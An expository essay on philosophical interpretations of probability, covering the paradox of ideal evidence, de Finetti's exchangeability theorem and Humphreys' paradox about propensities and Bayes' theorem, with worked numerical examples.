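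Mellor thought that the 1/2 she began with might also display a propensity. On his account, two partial beliefs seem reasonable on the first toss. One is 1/2, which displays "a propensity of the labelling set-up", and the other displays the coin's unknown bias. Which is more reasonable depends on what would count as repeating the bet. A gambler who bets on the first tosses of many coins from the machine should use 1/2, and one who bets on this coin repeatedly should use something else.

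Salmon objected that Mellor's theory was supposed to give each toss a single chance that is not relative to anything. If the chance depends on which series of bets the gambler has in mind, Salmon thought it simpler to say that the toss belongs to two possible sequences, with a different frequency of heads in each. This is a strong objection to Mellor's claim that the chance is unique, but it does not affect the calculation. Laplace reached 1/2 without a minting machine, by treating the two biases as equally likely because he had no reason to favour either. Where there is a machine, its tendency of 1/2 concerned which kind of coin it would produce, and it had already produced this coin before the toss.

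### The same credence on better evidence

A credence of 1/2 in heads can rest on almost no evidence or on a great deal. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads her credence evenly over every value from 0 to 1, so that her credence in heads is 1/2. If she tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads, her credence in heads on the next toss is still 1/2, though she has surely learned something. Salmon discusses this "paradox of perfect evidence" as a problem about betting on the colour of a ball from an urn. He argues that it might be rational to stake a large sum on a probability of 1/2 based on a massive sample, but foolhardy to do so without any sample.

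What she has learned appears in the spread of her credence over the possible biases. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, sets out the standard formulas for an even start. After k heads in n tosses, the average bias, weighted by her credences, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The variance, which measures the spread, is:

(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 2)² (n + 3)].

Before any tosses, the average is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.289. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the average is 501/1,002, which is still 1/2, but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.016. About 95 per cent of her credence now lies on biases between 0.47 and 0.53.

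The difference affects her expectations when she considers more than one toss. If the bias is p, the probability of two heads in a row is p². Her credence in two heads is the average of p², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance. Before any toss this is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. After the thousand tosses it is about 0.250.

| Starting point | Tosses so far | Credence in heads | Standard deviation of bias | Credence in two heads running | Credence in heads after one more head |
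|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.5005 |
| Laplace's coin (1/4 or 3/4) | None | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.625 |
| Laplace's coin (1/4 or 3/4) | 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.625 |

The last column shows what Lewis called resilience. One head moves the beginner's credence from 1/2 to 2/3 but barely moves the credence of someone who has seen a thousand tosses.

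With Laplace's coin, however, the 500 heads and 500 tails leave her credences unchanged, because each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail divides them by three. This result would be extremely unlikely with either kind of coin. Anyone who got it would start to suspect that the coin was fair, but her original credences ruled that out. Evidence can concentrate her credence around 1/2 only if she initially gave some credence to biases near 1/2.

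This explains what the tosses taught her, but not why she should hesitate over one large bet. D'Agostini (2016), in *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, describes a relevant demonstration. He takes six boxes of five black or white balls each, with the number of white balls running from zero in the first to five in the last, and picks one at random, unopened. Next to it he places an open box with five white balls and five black. If he offers a prize for drawing white, a sizable part of some audiences, often the majority, definitely prefers the open box. They still prefer it when he moves the prize to black, so they cannot simply think that the open box offers a better chance of winning. This is a form of the Ellsberg paradox. He changes their minds by pointing out that the six closed boxes contain 15 white and 15 black balls in all.

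For a single prize, D'Agostini seems right that the two boxes are equally good. Salmon's caution makes more sense when an opponent sets the terms of the bet, because someone who knows almost nothing about an urn has reason to worry that the opponent knows more.

### Popper's penny

In February 1958 Popper used the same pair of numbers to attack the subjective theory as a whole. He considered a subjectivist who gives a penny a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on some future toss. She then receives a report on, say, a million other tosses, in which heads came up 500,000 times, give or take 20. Her probability for heads is still 1/2. Popper inferred that on the subjective theory the report must be irrelevant to the toss and should leave her degree of rational belief "completely unaffected". He called this the "paradox of ideal evidence" and thought that subjectivists had no way out of it.

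Savage wrote to Popper on 25 March that he saw no paradox. He explained that someone who has the evidence of the million tosses gives probability 1/4 to two heads in a row, 1/8 to three, and so on. Someone without experience of the coin does not, and no evidence could affect the opinions of a person who did so from the start. Savage added the condition, which he assumed Popper had intended, that the coin has no tendency to alternate. A penny that always alternated between heads and tails would fit the report perfectly but would never land heads twice in a row.

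Popper's penny is the thousand-toss example with larger numbers, except that Popper fixed only the initial probability of 1/2 and left open how the subjectivist's credence was spread. If she was certain all along that the penny was fair, the report of the tosses should leave her opinion alone. If she started with an even spread, the report reduces the standard deviation to 0.0005 and changes almost everything about her opinion except the 1/2, which was the only number Popper considered. Stigler thinks Popper took subjectivists to reason with single numbers, when de Finetti, Savage and others reasoned with whole distributions. Popper's complaint also differed from Salmon's, because it was about whether the evidence was relevant rather than how much to stake on it.

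In his reply of 2 April, Popper conceded the point about the phrase "degree of rational belief" but did not address the one about two heads. He wrote that his fundamental criticism was that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with anyone's knowledge or belief, and that physics therefore needs an objective theory of probability. He was too busy to read Savage's book for at least five months, and in 1959 he reprinted the note essentially unchanged. Savage's arithmetic resolves the paradox but doesn't answer Popper's criticism, because someone can accept every step of the arithmetic and still think that physics needs propensities.

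### Can credences do without propensities?

Savage made his case with credences in one head, two heads and three heads, without using an unknown propensity. De Finetti had proved a theorem that makes this possible in general. It concerns credences he called exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect them. With Laplace's coin, for example, the credences for the first two tosses are 5/16 for two heads, 5/16 for two tails, 3/16 for a head and then a tail, and 3/16 for a tail and then a head. The last two are equal, as exchangeability requires. The tosses are not independent, since a head on the first raises the credence in a head on the second.

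De Finetti's representation theorem applies to sequences of tosses that could go on for ever. If a person's credences about such a sequence are exchangeable, then there is a single set of weights on the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, such that for any particular order of k heads and n − k tails:

Cr(that order) = the weighted average of p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

*Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes the agent's beliefs as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. She behaves as if she believed in a fixed but unknown bias p and had credences about its value. For Laplace's coin, biases of 1/4 and 3/4 each get a weight of 1/2. Such a mixture is guaranteed to exist only if the sequence could continue. If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black, the two possible orders are equally probable, but no mixture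 of biases rules out two whites while allowing one of each.

The theorem derives the weights from credences about visible results, so de Finetti held that the unknown propensity was dispensable. A person who thinks that talk of a coin's propensity is meaningless can still begin at 1/2 and move to 5/8 after a head. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes his 1974 preface, where he wrote that exchangeability yields "in a perfectly valid manner" the results that objectivists had wanted from equally probable, independent events. He had treated laws of nature in much the same way in *Probabilism*, arguing that they keep all their practical value for forecasting even though it is meaningless to call them true. Schwarz describes the corresponding suggestion that people who reason about chances are using this representation of their own credences rather than reasoning about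 a physical magnitude.

Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, admires de Finetti but warns against reading too much into de Finetti's theorem. A person with exchangeable credences must be certain that the proportion of heads will approach a limit, which she can take to be p. This commits her to believing in p but does not guarantee that anything in the world corresponds to it, because her certainty is a fact about her and "could be quite out of touch with reality". Dawid's warning does not support Popper, however, since Dawid, like Gillies, classes single-case propensities as metaphysical.

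An objectivist can ask why anyone should treat a series of trials as exchangeable. Somebody who knows that a hidden electromagnet reverses between throws of Salmon's magnetic die will not treat odd and even throws as interchangeable. With an ordinary die, the natural reason to treat all throws as interchangeable is a belief that the set-up has the same tendency each time and that no throw affects the next. A follower of de Finetti can answer that this belief is only a further set of credences about magnets and results. Both may be right, since the theorem shows only that someone who believes in propensities and someone who does not can have the same expectations and learn from the tosses in the same way. If they do, their success in learning cannot settle whether the coin has a propensity.

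Lewis was a subjectivist about credence but saw no reason to give up chance. He pointed out that a person can believe, to some degree, that a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year. He also refused to identify chance with limiting frequency, because the two can differ.

### Propensities or predictions?

D'Agostini, a physicist, takes a position close to Lewis's and speaks freely of "probabilities of propensities". A box with i white balls out of five has a propensity of i/5 to yield white. He treats this propensity as a physical property of the box, like its mass. In his demonstration he draws a ball from the closed box, shows it and puts it back. If it is white, the box with no white balls is ruled out. The other five should have credences of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, because a box with more white balls is more likely to have yielded one. The credence in a second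 white is then 11/15, or 0.73. Many people rule out the box with no white balls but treat the other five as still equally likely, which would make the probability of a second white 3/5. After four whites in a row, the credence in a fifth is 0.90.

The credence in white on the first draw is 1/2 for both D'Agostini's closed box and his open box. For the open box, this number is also the propensity. For the closed box, it is an average over six possible propensities, none of which is 1/2. He ends the game by returning the closed box to the others and shuffling them, so that nobody ever learns which it was. He points out that physicists cannot open an electron to check its mass either. He adds to de Finetti's slogan "Probability does not exist" that "propensity might, but it is in most cases uncertain" and may change with time.

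Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes dropping the distinction between the two kinds of probability. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which picks out some features of a situation and feeds them into a model. For instance, the usual odds at roulette ignore the speed of the ball, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better. Höltgen concludes that there are no true probabilities to discover. He instead judges predictions by calibration, meaning that the probabilities assigned to a set of events should add up to the number of those events that occur.

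Laplace's coin shows that calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same tosses. Suppose that the machine makes 1,600 coins, half with a 3/4 propensity for heads and half with a 1/4 propensity, that someone tosses each coin twice, and that the results match the propensities exactly. The second toss then produces 800 heads. One forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every second toss, which adds up to 800. Another gives 5/8 after a head and 3/8 after a tail, which adds up to 500 + 300. A third, who knows each coin's bias, gives 3/4 or 1/4, which adds up to 600 + 200. All three are calibrated. Höltgen grants that sharper forecasts are more useful, but he holds that the third forecaster's probabilities are no more the true ones than the first's.

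A propensity theorist will answer that radioactive decay is a better test than a coin, because anyone who measured the toss closely enough could improve on the third forecaster too. Salmon knew of no reason to think that carbon-14 atoms could be sorted into those more and those less likely to decay. Höltgen replies that physicists still disagree about whether quantum mechanics is deterministic, and that his account works either way.

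The probability of a cause given its effect also poses no problem for Höltgen's approach. A prediction may concern the past, provided that the method has no access to the answer. If someone gives each of the 44 failed light bulbs a probability of 14/44 of having come from factory B, the predictions add up to 14, the number that did. Höltgen shows that, for predictions already calibrated on an event B and on "A and B", the ratio definition of conditional probability is exactly what calibration requires on the occasions when B occurs, whichever event came first. But he achieves this by giving up physical probabilities altogether, and those are what a propensity theory is meant to describe.

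## How does Paul Humphreys argue that propensities break Bayes' theorem?

Humphreys' argument first appeared in print in 1979, when Salmon reported a private remark by Humphreys that there seem to be no propensities to match "inverse" probabilities, such as the probability of a cause given its effect. Salmon gave the example of a corpse, which does not have a propensity of 3/4 to have been shot. He concluded that propensity, used as a causal concept, "seems to inherit the temporal asymmetry of the causal relation".

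The corpse example suggests a problem, but a phrase can sound strange without being contradictory. Humphreys later distinguished informal versions of the problem, which only conflict with ordinary expectations, from formal versions, which end in an explicit inconsistency. He published a formal version in 1985, in *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities*. Fetzer had already named the problem Humphreys' paradox in 1981.

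### Influence in one direction

Humphreys began his 1985 paper with informal examples. Dispositions usually have a direction. A window tends to break when a stone hits it, but a broken window has no tendency to attract stones. Propensities seem to be similar. Light falling on a metal surface can raise the metal's propensity to emit electrons, but the emission of electrons does not change the propensity of light to fall there. Heavy smoking raises a person's propensity to develop lung cancer, but lung cancer does not raise the propensity to smoke. Humphreys specified that the cancer is undiscovered, since a diagnosis might well change the patient's habits.

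In the probability calculus, by contrast, relevance always runs both ways. Dividing both sides of Bayes' theorem by P(B) gives:

P(B given A) / P(B) = P(A given B) / P(A).

So if B makes A four times as probable, A makes B four times as probable. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 smoke heavily, and 30 of them develop lung cancer, as do 8 of the other 800. The probability of cancer is 0.038 overall and 0.15 among the heavy smokers, 3.9 times as high. The probability of heavy smoking is 0.20 overall and 30/38, or 0.79, among those with cancer, also 3.9 times as high.

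The 0.79 is uncontroversial as a proportion of patients, or as a doctor's credence that a particular patient smoked. It is strange only as a propensity, because a hidden tumour would then seem to almost quadruple someone's tendency to smoke. A defender of propensities could answer that the 0.79 does not measure any effect of the tumour. To rebut this answer, Humphreys needed a case in which one propensity gets two different values.

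### The half-silvered mirror

Humphreys imagines a source that emits photons towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some through and reflects others. Some photons miss the mirror. He treats what a photon does at the mirror as irreducibly random, meaning that no hidden detail determines it in advance. The source emits photons so slowly that two are almost never in flight together, so we can talk about a particular one.

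Let I be the event that a particular photon reaches the mirror, and T the later event that it passes through. All the propensities in the example belong to a single moment, before the photon has had time to reach the mirror. They also share the same background conditions, which include everything that affects their values at that moment and which the formulas below leave out. Humphreys assumed three propensities:

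- The photon has some propensity to reach the mirror, but is not certain to: Pr(I) = 0.8.
- If it reaches the mirror, it has some propensity to pass through: Pr(T given I) = 0.5.
- If it does not reach the mirror, it has no propensity to pass through: Pr(T given not-I) = 0.

The figures 0.8 and 0.5 are illustrative. Humphreys required only that Pr(I) be strictly between 0 and 1 and that Pr(T given I) be greater than 0. Suárez points out in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* that each assumption explains something an observer could record: some photons reach the mirror and others don't, some of those that reach it get through, and none get through without reaching it. If 1,000 photons divide in exact proportion to these propensities, the results are as follows.

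| | Passes through | Does not pass through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the mirror | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Misses the mirror | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The table obeys the calculus, as any table of proportions does. The conflict comes from one more premise, the conditional independence principle, or CI. According to CI, an earlier event's propensity is the same whether or not a later event occurs. For the photon this means:

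Pr(I given T) = Pr(I given not-T) = Pr(I) = 0.8.

### Two contradictions

Bayes' theorem assigns a different value to Pr(I given T). By the law of total probability, the photon's overall propensity to pass through is:

Pr(T) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Bayes' theorem then gives:

Pr(I given T) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.

CI gives 0.8, and one propensity cannot have both values. Bayes' theorem and CI also give different values for a photon that does not pass through. Its propensity to have reached the mirror is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 0.67, by Bayes' theorem, but 0.8 by CI.

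The second contradiction does not use Bayes' theorem. The multiplication rule offers two ways to calculate the propensity for the photon both to reach the mirror and to pass through it. Working forwards in time:

Pr(I and T) = Pr(T given I) × Pr(I) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Working backwards, with the value that CI supplies:

Pr(I and T) = Pr(I given T) × Pr(T) = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

If a photon that passes through the mirror has a propensity of 0.8 to have reached it, then by additivity it has a propensity of 0.2 not to have reached it. Multiplying this by Pr(T) gives the missing 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 as the propensity for a photon to pass through the mirror without reaching it, which the set-up makes impossible.

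Neither result depends on the choice of numbers. Write q for Pr(I) and p for Pr(T given I), where q lies strictly between 0 and 1 and p is greater than 0. The law of total probability gives:

Pr(T) = p × q + 0 × (1 − q) = pq.

Bayes' theorem gives Pr(I given T) = pq / pq = 1, whereas CI gives q, which is less than 1. The multiplication rule also gives two values for Pr(I and T). Multiplying Pr(I) by Pr(T given I) gives pq, but multiplying Pr(T) by Pr(I given T) gives pq × q = pq². These are equal only if p is 0 or q is 0 or 1, and Humphreys' assumptions exclude all three cases. They differ by pq(1 − q), which is 0.08 in the example.

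The zero in the third assumption simplifies the algebra, but the argument would work without it. Suppose that photons that miss the mirror have some propensity r to arrive on the far side by another route, and that T now covers every photon that arrives there. Bayes' theorem becomes:

Pr(I given T) = pq / (pq + r(1 − q)).

This equals q only if r = p, in which case reaching the mirror does not affect a photon's propensity to get to the far side. So CI conflicts with Bayes' theorem whenever an earlier event with a propensity between 0 and 1 affects the propensity of a later one, as smoking affects the propensity to develop lung cancer. Humphreys meant the mirror to represent every set-up that generates conditional propensities between 0 and 1.

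Humphreys treats the law of total probability, which both contradictions use to find Pr(T), as a premise of his argument. Giving up the law might save the multiplication rule, but he notes that its proof requires no inverse probabilities. The proof divides the cases of T into those with I and those without, then multiplies forwards in time in each. CI does not conflict with the law, and the values it supplies satisfy the law when it is applied to I, since 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.8.

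Giving up the law would also have an odd result. The backward product equals 0.4 only if Pr(T) is 0.5, so a photon with a one-in-five propensity to miss the mirror would be just as likely to pass through it as a photon certain to hit it. It is much more natural to reject the step from one direction of conditional propensity to the other.

### Why accept CI?

The three assumptions about the photon are compatible with the calculus, so the argument depends on CI. Humphreys defended CI by imagining changes to the mirror. If a technician replaces the mirror with clear glass, every photon that reaches it will pass through, and if she replaces it with a metal plate, none will. Neither change affects the source's tendency to send photons that way, so about 800 in every 1,000 will still arrive. A photon's propensity to reach the mirror depends on the source and the path the photon takes from there,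 and events at the mirror come too late to change it.

These changes make it very plausible that Pr(I) is independent of what the mirror does to photons. But CI makes a further claim, about Pr(I given T). Whether the mirror is clear glass or half-silvered, all the photons that pass through have reached it, so a frequentist will say that the probability of I given T is 1 in both cases. The imagined changes do not refute the frequentist, and they support CI only for someone who already takes Pr(I given T) to be the strength of the photon's tendency to reach the mirror, in circumstances where it later passes through. That reading is natural if a conditional propensity describes how one event physically affects another. McCurdy and Miller, who reject CI, read conditional propensities differently.

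Humphreys warned against treating CI as a claim about evidence. Someone who detects a photon behind the mirror should be certain that it reached the mirror. Her credence in I given T is 1, and she can calculate it with Bayes' theorem, just as Anna used a missing hen to revise her credence in a fox. CI is compatible with this because it concerns the tendency of the source before the photon arrived, which her discovery cannot have strengthened.

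CI is also easy to confuse with the claim that later events do not cause earlier ones. Humphreys points out that the initials stand for conditional independence, not causal independence. Two events can be correlated although neither causes the other, for instance because they have a common cause. Suárez notes that a cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect, because it may promote the effect by one route and inhibit it by another, so that the influences cancel. The absence of backward causation therefore does not establish CI for probabilities in general. In the table, passing through the mirror has no influence on anything earlier, yet 100 per cent of the photons that pass through have reached the mirror, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. Suárez accepts that CI is generally false of probabilities, but he thinks that it often holds for propensities, and he takes this contrast as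 a sign that propensities and probabilities are different things.

More experiments would not settle the matter. An experimenter can test the three assumptions about the photon by running the set-up many times and counting. To test CI, she would naturally look only at the photons that passed through and count how many had reached the mirror. She will find that all of them had, which seems to support Bayes' theorem. A defender of CI will reply that she has selected the photons by their later fate, which changes which photons she counts but not how strongly the source tended to send each of them to the mirror. This is a fair reply, but it means that the value of 0.8 for Pr(I given T) rests on a general principle and not on any frequency observed in the experiment. Humphreys acknowledges the underlying question of whether the values of conditional propensities should come from physical theory,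 from data or from broad principles of this kind.

### Time, meaning and conditionals

Humphreys considered several ways to avoid his conclusion without rejecting CI outright. One is to attribute the asymmetry to time order, because T comes after I and any quantity that relates dated events might cause problems when applied from a later event to an earlier one. The dates alone cannot be responsible, since frequencies and credences relate the same dated events and obey Bayes' theorem. The argument also doesn't rely on the past being settled, because Humphreys evaluates every propensity at a time when both events are still in the future.

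An example from Suárez supports the view that the asymmetry comes from causation. From ten years of travel, he estimates the probability that he flies to North America at 0.9 in spring and 0.4 in a randomly chosen season. Spring is a quarter of the year, so the probability that it is spring, given that he flies, is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.4, or 0.56. Spring gives him a propensity to fly, but his flying doesn't give the season a propensity to be spring. This asymmetry remains even though the two have no order in time, since a flight in April happens during spring.

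Another response is to declare a propensity conditional on a later event meaningless. Pr(I given T) would then have no value, so it could not contradict the value of 1 that comes from Bayes' theorem. But propensities would still fail to match the calculus, in which P(I given T) has a value whenever P(T) is greater than 0. Humphreys notes that on this view propensities are at best an incomplete interpretation of the calculus. He does not accept the view, because people can sensibly discuss whether a man who falls ill with influenza had a propensity, given his illness, to have met the carrier. They may decide that there is no such propensity, or that it exists and has the value zero. These are different answers, but both presuppose that the question makes sense. Philosophers have since proposed several rival principles for what the value should be.

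A more radical proposal replaces conditional probabilities with conditional statements, such as "if the photon were to reach the mirror, it would have a propensity of 0.5 to pass through". Fetzer has worked on an approach of this type. The propensity is then in the second half of the statement, and no rule of the probability calculus reverses the statement, so the contradiction disappears.

The "if" in such a statement has to be stronger than the conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. With that conditional, the statement's propensity would be the photon's propensity either to miss the mirror or to pass through it, which is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the wrong number. Even with a suitable "if", accepting the proposal means accepting most of Humphreys's conclusion. Conditional probability is a central part of the calculus, and anyone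 who has to replace it to describe propensities has stopped treating them as standard probabilities.

### Two claims about identity

The corpse is a counterexample to the claim that every objective probability is a propensity. There is a probability that this person died of a gunshot, but no tendency corresponds to it. The same is true of the 0.32 probability that the light bulb that failed early came from factory B. The mirror is a counterexample to the converse claim, that every propensity is a probability. If CI is true, the photon's propensity to reach the mirror, given that it passes through, is 0.8, and no probability function can include this value along with the other three.

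*Propensities and Pragmatism* (Suárez 2011) calls the identification of propensities with probabilities the identity thesis. Suárez's later critique divides it into two halves, the claim that every objective probability is a propensity and the claim that every propensity is a probability. The first half covers only objective probabilities because many propensity theorists also recognise personal ones. He thinks counterexamples to it are extremely common. "Having a propensity to" is typically a one-way relation, so whenever a conditional probability represents a propensity, its inverse arguably represents none.

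Someone who thinks that inverse propensities do not exist must give up the first half, that all objective probabilities are propensities. She can keep the second half, that propensities obey the calculus, because the propensities she recognises in the mirror example (0.8, 0.5 and 0) do obey it. Someone who accepts CI must give up the second half, because she thinks that inverse propensities exist and have values that the calculus forbids. The mirror example is therefore more ambitious than the corpse example, but it requires a more controversial premise. The corpse example requires only the judgement that a dead body has no tendency towards a particular past.

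Laggner (2026) still uses this division. *Propensities Without Magnitudes* attributes the identity thesis to nearly every propensity theorist in history, including Popper, Fetzer, Miller and Gillies, and argues that it fails because Salmon's examples refute one half and Humphreys' paradox refutes the other. Laggner also cites a separate objection by Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford that if propensities are supposed to explain why there are probabilities, they cannot be probabilities themselves, or the explanation will be circular. This objection does not use Bayes' theorem, and it would remain even if someone refuted CI. But it has no force against a theorist who offers propensities only as an account of what probability statements mean.

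### What should give way?

If Humphreys is right, propensities fail Salmon's criterion of admissibility, since they make a theorem of the calculus false. Humphreys thought we should give up the criterion, whereas the usual conclusion would be that the propensity theory is a bad theory of probability. He thought that propensities were a promising account of chance, and that if chances in the world do not obey the calculus, then the calculus is not the correct theory of chance.

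Humphreys recalls that in 1985 he tentatively suggested treating probability theory as contingent. A contingent theory may be true of one subject and false of another, and we need evidence about the subject to tell which. On this view, the calculus could hold for proportions of light bulbs but not for the tendencies of a photon. By 2004 he was firmer, denying that the standard calculus holds for every kind of chance. In *Some Thoughts on Wesley Salmon's Contributions to the Philosophy of Probability* (2004), he proposed that theories of chance need only be contingently true, and presented this as a natural extension of Salmon's later views on propensities.

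Suárez finds this reaction extreme. The contradiction arises only if we assume that propensities are probabilities. Without that assumption, Bayes' theorem still holds for probabilities of every kind. Humphreys and Suárez agree that the calculus does not describe propensities, but they disagree about whether that is a defect in the calculus. The answer depends on whether the calculus was meant to be a theory of physical chance.

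Salmon had already taken a position like Suárez's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he endorsed Humphreys' objection and preferred to regard propensities as probabilistic causal tendencies. In his 1979 article, Salmon gave the example of a golf ball flying towards a window. The ball has a propensity to shatter panes of a certain type, which it can realise only if such a pane lies in its path. He allowed that the strength of this propensity might equal the probability that the glass will break. But the propensity belongs to the process that connects the stroke to the breakage, and no process runs back from the broken glass to the golfer.

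Salmon took the probability calculus to describe frequencies. In his view, when someone throws a die repeatedly, the probability of a six is the frequency of sixes, while the propensity is the strength of the tumbling die's tendency to produce one. He also thought it natural to identify propensities in quantum theory with wave amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate probabilities. Amplitudes are not probabilities, so on this view these propensities could not be probabilities either.

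On this view, the probability of 1 that Bayes' theorem gives for the photon is a frequency, since every photon that passes through the mirror has reached it, and no propensity has to match that frequency. Humphreys could not fully accept Salmon's solution because he considered single-case chances better than frequencies, at least in models where the probabilities come from a theory rather than a count of cases. Salmon's solution preserves Bayes' theorem but leaves propensities without rules for combining them. In 1979 Salmon suggested only that the strength of a propensity may sometimes equal a probability.

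## What could a propensity conditional on a later event mean?

Philosophers have used three principles to give such a propensity a value, and Humphreys compared them in 2004. Applied to the half-silvered mirror, they give different values for a photon's propensity to reach the mirror, conditional on its later passing through:

- CI: nothing that happens later affects the propensity, so it stays at 0.8.
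- Zero influence: a later event cannot help to bring about an earlier one, so the propensity is 0.
- Fixity: by the time the later event happens, the earlier one has either happened or failed to happen, so the propensity is 1 or 0.

A fourth position is that the inverse propensity has no value. Humphreys rejects it because people can sensibly discuss such propensities. That is a good reason to think the phrase has a meaning, but a meaningful phrase can still lack a value, as "six divided by zero" does. *A note on probability and Hilbert's VI problem* (2015) counts the undefined value among the variants of the paradox and mentions a set of axioms by Alfréd Rényi that allows it.

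Unlike Humphreys, Suárez treats having no propensity as equivalent to having a propensity of zero. Popper wrote in 1990 that "a propensity zero means no propensity". David Miller noticed that one can argue for zero influence by adding the converse, that no propensity means a propensity of zero. The converse is doubtful, since a photon has a mass of zero but the number seven has no mass at all. The distinction matters here because a propensity can contradict Bayes' theorem only if it has a value, even if that value is zero.

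### Three readings of the condition

The three principles rest on different ideas of what a conditional propensity is. Humphreys paired each with a reading that he had met in published and unpublished discussions, and admitted that his versions might be somewhat crude. (He also described the co-production reading, on which a conditional propensity belongs to the initial set-up and relates two outcomes that it may produce.)

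On the temporal-evolution reading, a propensity changes as events unfold. Lewis described a walk through a labyrinth in which the chance of reaching the centre by noon varies with each turn, and stays at 100 per cent once the walker gets there. Similarly, a photon leaves the source with a propensity of 0.4 to pass through the mirror. If it reaches the mirror, this propensity rises to 0.5, the value of Pr(T given I). If it misses, the propensity falls to 0.

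The photon's propensity to reach the mirror starts at 0.8, then becomes 1 if the photon arrives or 0 if it misses. Passing through the mirror happens too late to change it. On this reading, only present conditions affect a propensity, never hypothetical future ones, so Humphreys concluded that CI is true. But by the time the photon passes through, its propensity to have reached the mirror is already 1. CI therefore holds only if we use the value from before the photon arrived.

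The renormalisation reading is named after a procedure in the probability calculus. To find the probability of I given T, a statistician can discard the 600 photons in every 1,000 that do not pass through and treat the remaining 400 as the whole. Humphreys thought this procedure unsuitable for propensities, which are features of the world and not properties of sets. On the renormalisation reading, we instead ask what the propensity is at the time of the condition.

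For Pr(T given I), we jump to the moment when the photon reaches the mirror and find a propensity of 0.5, as on the temporal-evolution reading. For Pr(I given T), we jump to the later moment when the photon passes through. By then it has already reached the mirror, so the value is 1. If the photon does not pass through, Pr(I given not-T) is 1 if it bounced off the mirror and 0 if it missed. Fixity is therefore true on this reading.

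On the causal-influence reading, a conditional propensity measures how strongly one event tends to bring about another. *Bayes's Theorem* (Fitelson 2003), a review of a book with the same title, describes the propensity of X given Y as presumably Y's causal propensity to bring about X. Unless causes can work backwards in time, a photon's passing through the mirror cannot help it reach the mirror, so Pr(I given T) is 0.

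Some physicists still write about propensities in this way. *Potentiality realism* (2023) takes propensities to quantify indeterministic causal connections, and concludes that Bayes' rule is valid for probabilities but not for propensities. Following the physicist Leslie Ballentine, it calls Humphreys' result a theorem rather than a paradox, because the result follows validly from its assumptions. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) also treats propensities as measures of directed causal tendencies. It illustrates the direction with a person's propensity to drink a glass of cold water given that the day is extremely hot, since drinking the water does not heat the day.

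The causal-influence reading has trouble even when the condition comes first. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the first toss has no effect on the second. A strict measure of influence would give a propensity of 0 for heads on the second toss given heads on the first, although the calculus and any experimenter would give 1/2. A defender could answer that the propensity measures the whole tendency of the set-up once the condition is in place, including whatever the condition does not change. That gives 1/2 for the coin, but passing through the mirror does not change the source's tendency of 0.8, so by the same reasoning Pr(I given T) should be 0.8, as CI requires, and not 0.

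*Potentiality realism* also says that frequencies should reveal propensities, through the law of large numbers. But zero influence has the same problem as CI, because no count of photons will yield the value it assigns to Pr(I given T). A defender of zero influence therefore has to derive that value from the direction of causation.

### Milne's die and two coins

Humphreys credited the fixity principle to Peter Milne. In *Can There Be a Realist Single-Case Interpretation of Probability?*, Milne (1986) argued that conditional probabilities, with some well-defined exceptions, make no sense as real features of a single trial. He thought propensity theorists could answer the corpse example by separating the conditions that generate an outcome from the outcomes themselves, so his own argument concerns conditional probabilities of one outcome given another.

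Milne imagined an unbiased die in a world where nothing determines in advance how it will land. The probability of a six is 1/6 and the probability of an even number is 1/2, so the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. What feature of that world could this 1/3 measure? It cannot be the chance of a six once the die has landed on an even number, because a six is then certain if the die landed on 6 and impossible if it landed on 2 or 4. Nor is there an earlier moment when the result is already even but the number is still undecided, since the die lands even by landing on 2, 4 or 6.

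The argument depends on how the die produces its result. Suppose a random device first chooses between a bag of odd-numbered balls and a bag holding balls 2, 4 and 6, then draws a ball from the chosen bag. After it chooses the even bag and before it draws, there really is a 1/3 chance that it will draw the six. The arithmetic is the same as for the die, but here there is a period when the number is certain to be even but could still be 2, 4 or 6.

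Milne's second example is a pair of coins, tossed one after the other. The calculus gives a probability of 1/2 for heads on the second toss given heads on the first, and also for heads on the first given heads on the second. The first of these probabilities can be interpreted as the second coin's chance of landing heads once the first has landed heads. The other can't be interpreted as a chance, because by the time the second coin has landed heads, the first toss is over and its outcome is no longer a matter of chance. If someone tosses both coins at once, neither conditional probability can be interpreted as a chance.

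This argument does not depend on whether later events can influence earlier ones. Milne pointed out that an even number does not settle whether the die shows a six, and heads on the second toss does not settle how the first toss came out. In each example, the chance is 0 or 1 because the other event is already settled when the condition occurs, whatever settled it. Zero influence, by contrast, needs the premise that causes do not work backwards.

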